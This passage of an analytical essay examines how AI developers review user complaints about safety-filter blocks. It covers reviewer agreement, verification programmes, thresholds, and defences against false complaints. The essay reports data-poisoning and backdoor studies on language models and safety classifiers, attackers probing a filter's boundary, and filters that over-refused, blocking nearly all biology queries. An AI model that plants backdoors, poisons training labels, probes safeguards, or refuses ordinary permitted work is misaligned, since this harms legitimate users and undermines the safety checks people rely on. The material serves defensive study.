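Liu and colleagues also tested whether feedback improves a model. They had a stronger model rewrite criticised answers, with or without the user's criticism, and trained smaller models on the results. Including the criticism helped in three of four comparisons on MT-Bench, a set of 80 short questions, but made the results worse in all four on the longer and harder tasks of WildBench. The September 2026 paper *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* disputes the conclusion that feedback is too noisy to use, and attributes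 that conclusion to the automated judges that scored such experiments. But the researchers first had to remove much of the feedback. They asked a language model whether each comment would apply to every user with the same question, and only 47.9% of comments passed. In their example of a comment that fails, a user asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should have been vegan.

Some complaints about blocks give information about the user, and others about the filter. If a user writes "I'm authorised to test this system", no rule for the general public can take that into account. But a complaint that the filter flags a wine preservative as a chemical weapon is just as useful if the sender is lying about being a winemaker.

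### Disagreement among reviewers

Human reviewers disagree too, and a developer needs to know how often. The usual measure is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Suppose two reviewers sort the same 100 reports and agree on 70. If each reviewer labels half of them as margin blocks, a quarter as rule errors and a quarter as correct blocks, they would agree on 37.5% by chance. Kappa is then (0.70 − 0.375) ÷ 0.625, or 0.52.

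Two researchers on Liu and colleagues' team independently labelled about 54 conversations. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.70 on whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 when they also had to choose its exact type. They were applying written guidelines to a fairly simple question. Deciding whether a request is dangerous takes more expertise and leaves more room for different attitudes to risk, so reviewers of borderline requests could easily agree less.

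Real complaints are also harder to judge than errors planted by researchers. In the September 2026 study, people checked an automated judge's verdicts on whether a revised answer had fixed the problem. Their agreement with the judge (kappa) was 0.81 for planted errors but only 0.24 for problems raised in real users' comments. This is partly because users often say that something is wrong without saying how to fix it.

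These disagreements distort audits as well as individual verdicts. The invented audit of Filter A found that 21% of blocks were wrongful. If its reviewers recognise 90% of wrongful blocks but also mistake 5% of correct blocks for wrongful ones, the true share is (0.21 − 0.05) ÷ (0.90 − 0.05), or about 19%. That correction is small, but the same reviewers could judge 5% of blocks wrongful when the filter had made no wrongful blocks. To estimate the reviewers' error rates, the developer can have specialists in the relevant field (virologists for virology requests) judge a random sample of the same cases again, without seeing the first verdict.

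### Language models as first reviewers

A developer with thousands of reports will want a language model to read them first. How well this works depends on the task. Liu and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, to find feedback in whole conversations. It found only 36% of the feedback, and 39% of the messages it picked out weren't feedback. Newer models are much better, though the only figure to compare with these is for a different task. In the September 2026 study, a person checked 165 of Gemini 3 Flash's verdicts on whether a comment applied to all users, and judged 86.1% right and 7.3% wrong. The person didn't know enough about the subject to judge the rest.

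More worryingly, the same study found that a strong judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was much worse at choosing between two revised answers when a larger model had written them. In cases with planted errors where only one answer had fixed the error, it preferred that answer 80.9% of the time when a small model had written both, but only 54.6% of the time when a larger model had, with ties counted as failures. For real users' complaints the figures were 54% and 34%, but these are less reliable because the researchers used the automated verdicts with a kappa of 0.24 to decide which answer was correct.

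Models were worst at judging the problems they couldn't solve. Gemini 3 Flash, acting as a judge, picked the correct answer for 87.7% of the problems it could fix unaided and 72.2% of those it could fix only with a user's help. A filter and an automated reviewer may likewise make the same mistakes, especially if one company trained both from the same written rules. If the filter blocked a harmless request because it misinterpreted an unusual term, the reviewer may do the same and reject the complaint.

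A language model is safest when it groups similar reports, collects the context and drafts a verdict for a person to review. If it also rejects reports by itself, people should reread a random sample of the rejections. Suppose it rejects 600 of 1,000 reports, and people reread 60 of those and find six that were justified. The model has probably wrongly rejected about 60 complaints in total, although with such a small sample the real number could plausibly be from 30 to 120.

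### Verifying who is asking

A better reviewer or model can't determine a user's purpose if the text doesn't show it. Trusted-access programmes try to establish that purpose in advance by checking the person. In the virology example, suppose that 80% of honest applicants and only 2% of dishonest ones pass an identity and employment check. About one in 40,000 of those who pass is dishonest, compared with one in 1,500 of those who merely say that they do vaccine research. Under the assumptions made earlier, the rate among those who pass is low enough to justify an answer.

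Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program began with a single level of access for Opus and Sonnet models. Since October 2026 it has had three tiers, which also cover Mythos, a restricted line of more capable models.

| Tier | Work it permits | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking whether vulnerabilities are real | Organisations and individuals | No default limit for organisations | Two days |
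| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

An individual must show a government-issued photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. An organisation must also give its legal name, address and registration number. All applicants describe their security work, and organisations must confirm that they use multi-factor authentication and replace their API keys (the codes that give software access to the model) at least every seven days. Red Team applicants face many more requirements, including background checks on staff and evidence of real testing work. For example, a small testing firm without formal accreditation must have been registered for at least a year, employ two certified testers and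 supply a recent client reference, test report or contract. Anthropic and the US government jointly review applications for the top tier.

In return, the company loosens its cybersecurity filters on the covered models. It doesn't loosen the biology filters, and every tier still prohibits some activities, such as extortion and denial-of-service attacks. Approval covers work on the applicant's own systems, and a firm that wants to use its access for clients has to apply again. Fable isn't covered, so someone who complained about a block in Fable will have to switch models to benefit.

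OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber, for security professionals and organisations that do authorised work. The programme has at least two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Approval for Blue covers a particular person or service, project, model and product, and Red requires a separate approval, so verifying one's identity isn't enough to unlock the specialist models. A verified tester may still point the model at the wrong company's server. OpenAI leaves it to customers to prevent that, and tells those who connect a model to tools that can take sensitive actions to check each proposed action against the scope of the authorised work.

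Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals in the field access to Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with more permissive biology filters. Anthropic also told applicants for its rare-disease research grants that projects likely to hit the biology filters might qualify for exemptions. OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards can create "high friction" for researchers doing beneficial work. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is open only to select institutions that have service agreements with the company, and OpenAI considers their biosafety and security controls before admitting them. A vaccine scientist at a small laboratory may therefore have no way to apply for access to methods that an equally honest scientist at a large institute may get.

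### Objections to verification

Techtipsy's engineer read Anthropic's requirements and refused to apply, objecting to waiting days for permission to secure one's own service, handing over a passport, losing any exemption from data retention, and possibly still being turned down. The engineer instead used GLM 5.3, an openly available model hosted in Europe, which confirmed the flaw, helped fix it and checked the fix.

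The complaint about delay is fair. Two days is quick for a background check but far too slow for a one-line fix, which the engineer shouldn't have needed approval to make. Anthropic says that a contractor, Persona, holds the applicant's ID and selfie, and that Anthropic can view them when necessary but doesn't copy them. Applicants still have to trust a second company with their passports.

The objection about data retention was largely right when the programme was new. In April, Anthropic excluded organisations with zero data retention. By July, it let those that used its API join by setting up a separate workspace with data retention. Under the October terms, organisations with an exemption for Fable or Mythos can keep zero retention for internal work. The engineer's claim in November that applicants forfeit any exemption was therefore too broad, though it still holds for customers whose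 exemption doesn't cover those models.

People who work alone face a higher risk of refusal. An individual can get only Defense Access, so a freelance penetration tester who wants the filters loosened for exploit writing must apply as an organisation and meet the requirements for a firm. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, and Anthropic can withdraw access at its discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

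The companies argue that criminals value looser filters and will steal access if they can't get it honestly. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an extortion group that stole a victim's AI keys and used one of them for about three weeks to attack other organisations. A rule that keys must expire within seven days would have ended that use sooner. Storing data also helps limit misuse, because the company can check it for signs that a verified account has begun to attack strangers.

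The same investigation also exposes a weakness in verification. One of the extortionists claimed to have collected bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting flaws, from two of the companies being extorted. Anthropic invites bug bounty hunters to apply for Defense Access. Credentials show who someone is and what they can do, but they are much poorer evidence of what that person intends, so verification has to be combined with monitoring.

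Like Tim Becker, the engineer argues that attackers can do without Claude, since they can use open models with the safeguards removed. Anthropic's investigators did find serious criminals and suspected state spies using Claude, so at least some attackers prefer it to the alternatives. But the investigators chose these cases because they were notable, and the cases can't show how many other attackers went elsewhere. Blocking Claude from a task that GLM 5.3 can do probably protects nobody. The argument is much weaker for virology, where Anthropic believes its model offers help that people can't get anywhere else.

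### How verification changes the complaints

Verification also changes the evidence that reports provide. Filter A's developer received 40 justified and eight unjustified reports. Suppose that 30 of the justified ones came from security professionals who then joined a trusted-access programme and stopped complaining. The next month brings ten justified reports and eight unjustified ones. The filter still blocks the same things for everyone outside the programme, but the total has fallen by more than 60% and the justified share has dropped from 83% to 56%, which makes the filter look better and the remaining complainants look less credible.

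The developer therefore has to count verified and unverified users separately and re-estimate the reporting rate after each expansion of the programme. If it can store verified users' requests, it can also run the public filter on them as a shadow deployment to find legitimate work that the filter would have blocked.

Verified users still send some reports, and these are unusually easy to judge. Anthropic warns that even approved users may be blocked from work their tier permits. The reviewer doesn't have to guess who is asking. If the request falls within the user's tier, the block is a rule error.

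Granting an exemption can also let a developer close a complaint without correcting anything. If Anthropic had approved techtipsy's engineer for Defense Access, that might have satisfied the engineer, but the next programmer with a one-line security fix would have hit the same block. A reviewer who refers someone to a verification programme should still decide whether the original block was a rule error under the public rules and, if so, pass it on for correction.

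## False complaints from people the filter was right to stop

Some people have a reason to complain about blocks that they know were correct. A false complaint rarely gets them the blocked answer, even if it persuades a reviewer that the block was mistaken. But if the developer trains its next filter on the reviewer's verdict, the new filter may allow similar requests from everyone.

### What a dishonest complainant might want

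The most dangerous false complaints aim to get harmful examples labelled harmless. An extortion group that expects to need help with ransomware for months would benefit if reviewers labelled its blocked requests harmless and the developer retrained the filter on them. Researchers call this poisoning, the deliberate corruption of a model's training data.

Another aim of false complaints is to learn where the filter's boundary lies. Attackers can already probe it by rewording blocked requests, but a block shows only that an attempt failed. A reviewer's reply might also reveal whether the request was far over the line or just inside the safety margin, and which part of it triggered the block.

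A complainant may instead want a personal exemption. This motive applies mainly to ban appeals and applications to verification programmes, since reporting a single block doesn't loosen the filter for the person who reported it.

Others may just want to overwhelm the reviewers. A flood of false complaints delays the honest ones, tires the reviewers, and may convince the developer that complaints in general are worthless. Language models make this easy because they can write a thousand different, plausible complaints in minutes.

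False complaints may be uncommon. *User Appeals*, published by TSPA, a professional association for people who work in content moderation, argues that deliberate bad actors are "unlikely to waste their time on appealing", except perhaps as a protest. This is convincing for someone who wants one answer today, because rewording a request takes seconds, while a complaint may take months to affect a filter, if it ever does. It is less convincing for an organised group that would use a looser filter many times.

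No campaign of false complaints against an AI company's safety filter is publicly known. This is only weak evidence that none has happened, because developers publish little about how they use reports, and a successful campaign would look to outsiders like an ordinary decision to loosen the filter. The best evidence comes from email, where such campaigns did happen, and from laboratory experiments.

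### Spammers who reported their own mail as "not spam"

Email providers learn from users who move messages into or out of the junk folder. In 2010, Microsoft sued an alleged spammer for exploiting this on Hotmail, its email service. According to Virus Bulletin's *Microsoft sues alleged spammer for gaming Hotmail's spam filter* (2010), an associate of the defendant had argued that the messages couldn't be spam, since many users had moved them out of their junk folders. The defendant was believed to have created those users' accounts.

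The practice extended well beyond one defendant. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found that spammers were using hijacked accounts to vote "not spam" on incoming spam. By looking for groups of accounts that behaved alike, they identified 1.1 million suspicious accounts.

Gmail faced the same problem years later. In *Attacks against machine learning*, Bursztein (2018) described at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018 to skew Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as legitimate. Bursztein, who worked on Google's anti-abuse defences, attributed such attempts to some of the most advanced spammer groups but didn't say whether any of the four had worked.

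These cases show that bad actors sometimes use complaint systems, but the danger to AI filters may be smaller than the cases suggest. A spammer sends millions of similar messages and earns a little from each, so even a small shift in the filter is profitable. Someone who wants instructions for a weapon may need only a few answers. The spammers also had a button that fed their reports more or less directly into the filter's training. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has said that an individual complaint becomes a training example.

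Antivirus companies face a closer equivalent of a disputed block when a software maker claims they wrongly flagged its program. Some of these makers write malware, and Bursztein cites getting malicious programs marked as benign as one goal of poisoners. But an antivirus company can run the disputed file on an isolated computer and watch what it does, so it needn't rely on the maker's account. A reviewer of a blocked AI request can read what it asks for but can't test what the user would do with the answer.

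### How few poisoned examples it takes

Researchers used to measure poisoning as a percentage of the training data. Nelson, Barreno and colleagues showed in 2008 that an attacker who controlled 1% of the training messages could make SpamBayes, a spam filter, useless. If the percentage is what matters, a developer with a lot of honest data is fairly safe, because an attacker would need to supply an enormous number of examples.

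Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of planted documents matters more than their share of the training data. They trained language models of four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and planted documents meant to make them write gibberish whenever a particular phrase appeared. The attack failed with 100 planted documents but worked at every size with 250, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

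They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller round of training that gives a model its safety behaviour. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples hardly changed how many poisoned examples the attack needed. Fine-tuning is closer to how a developer trains a safety filter, which also uses a limited set of labelled examples.

Attackers can also poison a model through user feedback. Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Hypnosis*, studied an attacker who can only write prompts and click thumbs-up or thumbs-down, as any user can. In one experiment, they tried to make a model treat false financial news as true. With about 100 poisoned votes mixed into 10,000 ordinary ratings, the model chose the false headline in 73% of multiple-choice tests, compared with 34% when there were no poisoned votes. Its score on a general knowledge test barely changed,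 so a routine check of the model's quality wouldn't have revealed the attack.

The effect was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. In a preliminary test, the model repeated the planted falsehoods only 16% of the time, even though half of its 10,000 training examples were poisoned. The attack more often made the model write insecure code, which appeared in 60% of its answers to open-ended programming tasks. The experiments used small open models with about seven billion parameters, and Hillel and colleagues acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't test.

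In the most relevant experiment, *Rapid Poison*, Huang, Chang and colleagues (2026) tested a method for quickly retraining a filter when new jailbreaks appear, which they say Anthropic uses. They poisoned about 1% of the training data for LlamaGuard 4, an open safety classifier from Meta, by submitting only 18 items. Depending on the attacker's goal, the retrained classifier wrongly flagged up to 100% of a chosen kind of harmless request, or missed up to 96% of jailbreaks that carried a hidden signal.

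The poisoned data in that experiment entered through reports of jailbreaks, not complaints about wrongful blocks, and the training set had only 6,000 examples. A company with more data and more checks would probably be harder to attack. But the experiment suggests that an attacker could exploit honest complaints indirectly, by making a filter so strict that innocent users complain. Huang and colleagues point out that a developer whose filter suddenly blocks too many harmless requests may have to raise its threshold, which lets more harmful ones through.

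A developer can't use these numbers to predict how many false complaints its own filter could tolerate. Most of the experiments planted a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a rare signal, and ordinary examples do little to counteract it. Shifting a filter's judgement about ransomware in general is probably harder, since the training data already contain many correctly labelled requests for ransomware. Still, a few dozen bad labels could affect the filter even among thousands of good ones.

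### What careful reviewers let through

Human review is the obvious protection against false complaints, but it works less well than it sounds. Suppose a developer receives 200 honest reports about harmless requests and 1,000 hostile reports about harmful ones, and its reviewers judge 95% of each group correctly.

| Invented example | Reports | Labelled harmless | Labelled harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
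| Honest | 200 | 190 | 10 |
| Hostile | 1,000 | 50 | 950 |
| All | 1,200 | 240 | 960 |

Of the 240 requests that the reviewers label harmless, 50 are harmful, so about 21% of the new "harmless" labels are wrong. The reviewers make only 60 mistakes in 1,200 cases, but most of the mistakes are on hostile reports, because these outnumber honest ones five to one. The attacker can raise the share of wrong labels by sending more reports. With 10,000 hostile reports, the reviewers would label 500 harmful requests harmless, and 72% of the "harmless" labels would be wrong.

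To keep wrong labels below 5% in the original example, the reviewers would have to be right about 99% of the time. A large number of reports makes that accuracy harder to reach. At five minutes each, the 200 honest reports take about 17 hours to read and all 1,200 take 100 hours. If the reviewers hurry and their accuracy falls to 90%, the share of wrong labels rises to 36%.

The example also optimistically assumes that hostile reports are no harder to judge than honest ones. Anthropic wrote in its August post on biology that sophisticated actors know how to make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research. *High-quality Data Do not Mean Safe! Poisoning LLMs after Data Selection* (2026) describes a related problem in training data, where examples that look benign can pass a content check and still weaken a model's safety. If reviewers were right about only 85% of the hostile reports, 150 would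 get through, and 44% of the new labels would be wrong.

Requiring a second reviewer to agree with every "harmless" verdict can help a great deal. If the second reviewer is also 95% accurate and the two make their mistakes independently, only two or three hostile reports are still judged harmless, along with about 180 honest ones. This takes 240 extra reviews and rejects the complaints of roughly ten more honest users. But both reviewers tend to misjudge a well-disguised request. If the second reviewer also misjudges 25 of the 50 hostile requests that the first one passed, about 12% of the "harmless" labels are still wrong.

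### Reviewing without knowing who complained

A developer can also use blind adjudication, in which reviewers see the blocked exchange and the rules that applied, but not whether the user complained or what they said about the block. The developer mixes the reported blocks with blocks from a random audit and requests it already knows to be harmful.

Reviewing blocked requests without the complaints removes the influence of persistence, flattery and invented credentials. A request for ransomware looks the same to reviewers whether one person or 500 have complained. Including known harmful requests in the review also shows how often reviewers wrongly approve them, which is the mistake an attacker wants, so the developer doesn't have to assume that reviewers are 95% accurate.

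This hurts honest users when their explanation contains something useful, such as the programmer's remark in the earlier example that a blocked script scanned only a test server. The developer can avoid most of this harm by having the reviewer record a verdict before reading the explanation. If the verdict then changes, the reviewer notes which detail in the conversation supports the change, such as the server address belonging to a test network. An impression that the user sounds sincere would not be a good reason.

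### Limits on accounts and clusters

Bursztein recommends that no small group of users supply a large share of a filter's training data. A developer can cap the number of examples it takes from each account, or give each additional example from the same account less weight. If the 1,000 hostile reports came from 50 accounts and the developer took at most two from each, only 100 would reach the reviewers as possible training examples. About five would get past the reviewers, and fewer than 3% of the "harmless" labels would be wrong, as long as few honest users sent more than two reports.

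The cap doesn't stop an attacker who spreads the same reports over 500 accounts. Bursztein acknowledges that such limits are a major reason criminals trade in accounts and internet addresses. The developer then has to look for clusters of accounts with suspiciously similar behaviour, as Ramachandran and colleagues did.

Clustering sometimes flags honest people. Ramachandran and colleagues reported a false positive rate of only 0.17%, but if that rate applied to a provider with 100 million honest voters, the method would wrongly flag 170,000 of them. Honest complaints about AI filters can also look coordinated. Thirty nurses at one hospital may use the same network, hit the same block on the same morning and describe it in nearly the same words. A news story can also prompt thousands of strangers to send similar complaints at about the same time.

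The harm is much smaller if the developer still reads and counts a cluster's complaints but limits how many training examples they can supply. The nurses' 30 reports would still show that the problem affects many people, and a reviewer could still find that the filter had made a mistake, but the reports would add only two or three examples to the next training set. If the filter was wrong, those few may be enough, because the developer can write more examples once it understands the cause.

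Some platforms get fewer complaints by making it harder to complain. TSPA observes that longer forms cut the number of low-quality appeals but also put off honest users who doubt that anyone will listen. Longer forms seem a bad choice for an AI developer, because a program can fill one in a thousand times, while a patient with one question about a blood test will probably give up.

### Track records and new users

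A developer could give more weight to reports from people whose earlier reports were right. The EU's Digital Services Act applies this idea to reports of illegal content. Organisations with proven expertise can become "trusted flaggers", and they can lose that status if they send too many inaccurate notices. Husovec (2024) argues in *Fair Moderation Process* that the older rules, which required platforms to treat everyone's notices equally, rewarded people for sending many notices rather than good ones.

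A serious objection to weighting safety-filter reports by reputation is that it silences new and anonymous users, since the people who most need a correction may report only once in their lives. In the earlier invented audit, wrongful blocks on questions about lab results outnumbered those on debugging by 1,100 to 500, yet users sent only six justified reports about lab results and 30 about debugging. If the programmers have good records and their reports count in full, while the patients are new and theirs count for a fifth, debugging complaints outweigh lab-result complaints by 25 to one instead of five to one, even though more of the wrongful blocks were on lab-result questions.

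An attacker can also build a reputation by filing honest reports about obvious mistakes, which is easy, or take one over by hijacking an account with a good record. But an honest user who avoids leaving a history to protect their privacy starts each time without a reputation.

The objection holds against using reputation to decide who is right. A reviewer can recognize a plainly harmless request without knowing anything about the sender, and a history of accurate reports about debugging is no reason to release a dangerous one. The objection is much weaker against using reputation to decide whose report to read first, as long as new users' reports are eventually read. A developer could reserve, say, a third of its reviewers' time for randomly chosen reports from people with no record. European law makes a similar distinction. It gives trusted flaggers priority and a prompt decision but doesn't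 guarantee that the platform will agree with them.

### Suspending people who abuse complaints

The same law deals with people who repeatedly waste reviewers' time. Article 23 of the Digital Services Act, in the text published by the Council of the EU, requires online platforms to stop processing complaints for a while from people who frequently submit "manifestly unfounded" ones. The platform has to warn them first and judge each case individually. It must consider at least:

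- how many unfounded complaints the person sent in a given period
- what proportion of the person's submissions they made up
- how serious the misuse and its consequences were
- what the person intended, if the platform can tell

Platforms must explain this policy in their terms, with examples, and publish the number of suspensions. Small companies are generally exempt. Husovec notes that the Act forbids blanket caps on how many notices of illegal content one account or internet address can submit, but allows measures aimed at particular abusers.

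Platforms use this power often. In *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard added up the largest platforms' own figures for the second half of 2025 and found 1,654,304 suspensions for manifestly unfounded complaints, 1,516,915 of them by YouTube. YouTube decided about seven million complaints in the same period, or roughly five for every suspension. That rate of suspension seems high for a rule about people who complain frequently, though YouTube may not count the complaints it refused to process. KPMG lists Article 23 among the duties on which auditors gave the most negative opinions, so it would be risky to treat these figures as a count of dishonest users.

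Anthropic has a similar policy in *Report, block, and remove content from Claude*, a page about reporting harmful or unwanted content. The company reserves the right to stop processing notices from users who often send manifestly unfounded ones, and promises to warn them first. On the same page, it invites users to report safety mechanisms that get in their way, but doesn't expressly say that the policy covers those reports.

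Suspension is reasonable for someone who sends the same baseless complaint 500 times. It offers little protection against poisoning, because a competent attacker's complaints don't look manifestly unfounded. It could also punish honest users for disagreeing with the rules. A virologist who reports every block on legitimate work may send 20 complaints and have them all rejected, since the filter was meant to stop such requests. Developers should not count sincere objections to an intended block as abuse, and should keep suspended users' ability to complain separate from their access to the model.

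### Replies that give little away

To keep attackers from learning the filter's boundary, Bursztein advises developers to give minimal feedback, delay it as long as possible, and avoid detailed error codes or confidence values. For complaints, this would mean sending a short acknowledgement, then a general answer much later or no answer at all.

Giving vague replies to complaints has limited benefit when users can see every block, because an attacker can reword a request and see whether it gets through. Bursztein describes underground services that do something similar for malware, testing a file against all the main antivirus products before anyone uses it. A vague reply hides only what the block doesn't show, such as the filter's score or the phrase that raised it.

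Honest users lose more from deliberately vague or late replies. If they never learn whether a block was an error or a policy, they can't decide whether to reword the request, apply for looser filters or give up, and they have little reason to report the next block. Such replies may also be illegal where the Digital Services Act's complaint rules apply, because Article 20 requires a reasoned decision without undue delay.

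A sensible compromise is to tell the user the outcome and the policy area, but withhold the score and the exact trigger. Anthropic's API already names the policy area for most blocks, so repeating it gives attackers nothing new. The developer can also hold corrections until the next scheduled update and release many at once, which would make it hard for an attacker to tell which complaint, if any, had changed the filter.

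### Testing against harmful requests before release

The last defence assumes some poisoned examples have got through. The developer tests the retrained filter on a fixed set of harmful requests and doesn't release it if it misses too many. Bursztein calls this set a golden dataset and recommends including normal content too. He also suggests running the old and new filters on the same live traffic to see how much their decisions differ. Anthropic made a similar check in August. Before releasing its narrower biology filter, it checked that the filter would still generally trigger on harmful and dual-use content. It had loosened the filter by rewriting the rules with advice from internal and external experts, which gives false complaints much less influence than training directly on users' reports would.

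A single overall score can hide a targeted attack. Suppose the test contains 1,000 harmful requests, and the old filter blocks 950 of them, including all five that concern the technique the attacker cares about. If the new filter misses those five and nothing else changes, its score falls from 95% to 94.5%, which a team could easily dismiss as noise. The developer should instead look at every request that the old filter blocked and the new one allows. It should also add new harmful requests to the test on any subject where complaints have led to many new "harmless" labels.

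Even a thorough test can miss a hidden behaviour like the one Souly and colleagues planted, because the model behaves normally until the chosen phrase appears. Testing still burdens honest users less than the other defences do. It doesn't discount anyone's report or require anyone to prove who they are, and its main drawback for them is that genuine corrections arrive a little later.

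## How reports change rules, training data and thresholds

When reviewers confirm that a filter has made a mistake, its developer can raise the threshold, rewrite the rules, or add corrected examples to the training data and retrain the filter. Raising the threshold is quickest because it needs no training, but it loosens the filter on every subject at once. New rules and new examples take longer but can target a single kind of mistake.

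### The threshold trade-off

One way to choose a threshold is to set a cap on missed harm, the share of harmful requests that the filter lets through, and then solve a simple problem:

minimise the false positive rate, subject to missed harm ≤ cap

A higher threshold lowers the false positive rate but increases missed harm, so the best choice is the highest threshold that keeps missed harm within its cap. Sharma and colleagues instead capped false positives and looked for the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks. When the filter later improves, users get fewer wrongful blocks if missed harm is capped, but if false positives are capped, the filter catches more harm and users notice no change.

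In an invented example, a filter sees a million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the developer has capped missed harm at 1.5%.

| Option (invented figures) | Harmless requests blocked | False positive rate | Harmful requests missed | Missed harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present threshold | About 4,000 | 0.40% | 10 | 1% |
| Higher threshold | About 1,000 | 0.10% | 30 | 3% |
| Present threshold, new rule for lab results | About 1,200 | 0.12% | 12 | 1.2% |

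The higher threshold would spare about 3,000 harmless requests and let through 20 more harmful ones, but it would exceed the cap. A cap implies how many wrongful blocks the developer considers as bad as one missed harmful request, even if the developer never states a number. Here, keeping to the cap means rejecting a trade of 150 fewer wrongful blocks for each extra miss. If only 100 of the million requests were harmful, the same two thresholds would offer 1,500 fewer wrongful blocks per extra miss, and the cap would be much harder to defend. The developer could also pick a threshold in between that misses exactly 1.5% of harmful requests. If wrongful blocks fall at a steady rate as misses rise between the two thresholds, that would still leave about 3,250 wrongful blocks.

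Adding a rule works better than raising the threshold in this example, which assumes an audit has found that 2,800 of the 4,000 wrongful blocks were of patients' questions about lab results. The developer leaves the threshold alone, adds a rule that people may ask what a test result means, and retrains the filter. Wrongful blocks fall to about 1,200. The filter misses two more harmful requests because they were worded like questions about results. Users gain nearly as much as they would from the higher threshold, and 18 fewer harmful requests get through than if the threshold were raised.

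Changing the threshold can't separate two requests with the same score. If a patient's question about antibodies and a disguised request for help growing a virus both score 0.6, the filter must block both or allow both. After retraining on the new rule, the filter might score them 0.1 and 0.7, and the old threshold would then separate them.

Attackers can exploit even a specific exemption by imitating the requests it allows. The 1.2% in the table comes from harmful requests written before the rule existed. It could rise once attackers discover that questions about lab results get through, so the developer should have testers attack the exemption before release.

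A single cap on misses for all subjects would be crude, because helping someone scan a server does far less damage than helping someone grow a pathogen. The developer can set a lower cap where one miss could be catastrophic, and accept more wrongful blocks there. User reports can't show whether the filter meets these caps, because few people report misses.

### Rewriting rules and adding examples

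Rewriting a rule makes sense when complaints show that it is too broad or vague. If the rule is already clear but the filter misapplies it, corrected training examples work better. For example, if the rules plainly permit debugging and the filter still blocks debugging sessions, better wording will do little, and the developer needs to train the filter on more debugging sessions labelled harmless.

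When a filter learns from a constitution, changing the rules also means changing the training data, because the rules affect the filter only through the examples that a language model writes from them. The developer doesn't have to train on the reported request. A model could use the winemakers' complaints about sulphur dioxide to write several hundred questions about preserving wine, in many languages and styles. None of the users' own text would enter the training data, which would protect their privacy and make the labels much harder to poison.

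The new examples should include harmful requests too. If the developer adds only 500 harmless questions about sulphur dioxide in wine, the filter may learn to treat any mention of sulphur dioxide as safe. Pairing those questions with requests about releasing the gas in a crowded room helps the filter learn the distinction that the rule draws.

Disputed reports make poor training examples. In *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, the blogger thezvi quotes the system card for one of OpenAI's programming models, where OpenAI concedes that "experts may disagree on labels in edge cases". thezvi replies that it matters more whether the experts' labels reliably avoid marking harmful requests as harmless. That is the more serious worry, because a developer can tell from disagreement that a label is doubtful, while a mistake that every expert shares goes into the training data unnoticed. A cautious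 developer would train on the clear cases and send the disputed ones to whoever writes the rules.

Retraining is also less predictable than moving a threshold. Raising the threshold can only allow more requests, but a retrained filter may start blocking requests it used to allow, on subjects nobody complained about.

### The August update to Fable 5's biology filter

Anthropic combined new rules with retraining when it narrowed Fable 5's biology filter in August 2026. Anthropic describes the work, which took several weeks, in enough detail to follow it in order:

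1. Anthropic rewrote the filter's constitution and described harmless uses in detail so that the filter would learn to allow them.
2. It asked a range of experts, inside and outside the company, to comment on the changes.
3. It produced new training data from the revised constitution.
4. It retrained the filter on that data.
5. It checked that the new filter still generally triggered on harmful content and on dual-use research, and that it allowed a wider range of harmless requests.

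Anthropic presents the result as a filter that better distinguishes harmless requests from dual-use ones. This is the same kind of gain as in the invented lab-results example, and it let the company narrow its safety margin without simply accepting more risk. But Anthropic's only description of how well the filter still catches what it should is the word "generally". Without figures for missed harm before and after the change, outsiders can't tell how much of the improvement came from a more accurate filter rather than a more permissive one.

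It is also unclear how much users' reports contributed. Anthropic credits the experts by role and ends by hoping that users will continue to share feedback, but doesn't say what it did with the feedback it already had, though there was plenty. Constantin (2026), in *‘Access versus catastrophe’*, writes that users had reported harmless requests setting off the filter, sometimes stopping a session mid-task, and that the over-blocking had become a running joke.

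Complaints came before the update, but Anthropic had planned to loosen its filters before anyone could complain. In its launch announcement of 9 June, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic admitted that it had tuned the safeguards conservatively and promised to reduce false positives as quickly as it could. Reports therefore can't have been the only reason for the update, though they may have sped it up or influenced which harmless uses the new constitution described.

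Reports probably had little to add at that stage. Anthropic had chosen to block almost all biology queries, so it didn't need patients' complaints to find out that the filter was blocking questions about blood tests. The testing company Vals AI measured a refusal rate of nearly 100% on biology and cybersecurity questions, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. Reports became more valuable after August, because a filter that allows most ordinary biology makes rarer mistakes that its developer is less likely to predict.

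### Fewer fallbacks and fewer errors

Anthropic measured an 85% fall in biology fallbacks. If the old filter blocked nearly every biology request, roughly 15 in 100 would still fall back. The change is a big improvement for patients and students but does not help virologists.

Total fallbacks must have fallen by less than 85%, because the update affected only biology. If biology accounted for 40% of all fallbacks in a chat app, an 85% cut in biology fallbacks would reduce the total by 34%. In a programming tool where biology accounted for 5%, the total would fall by about 4%, and most programmers wouldn't notice.

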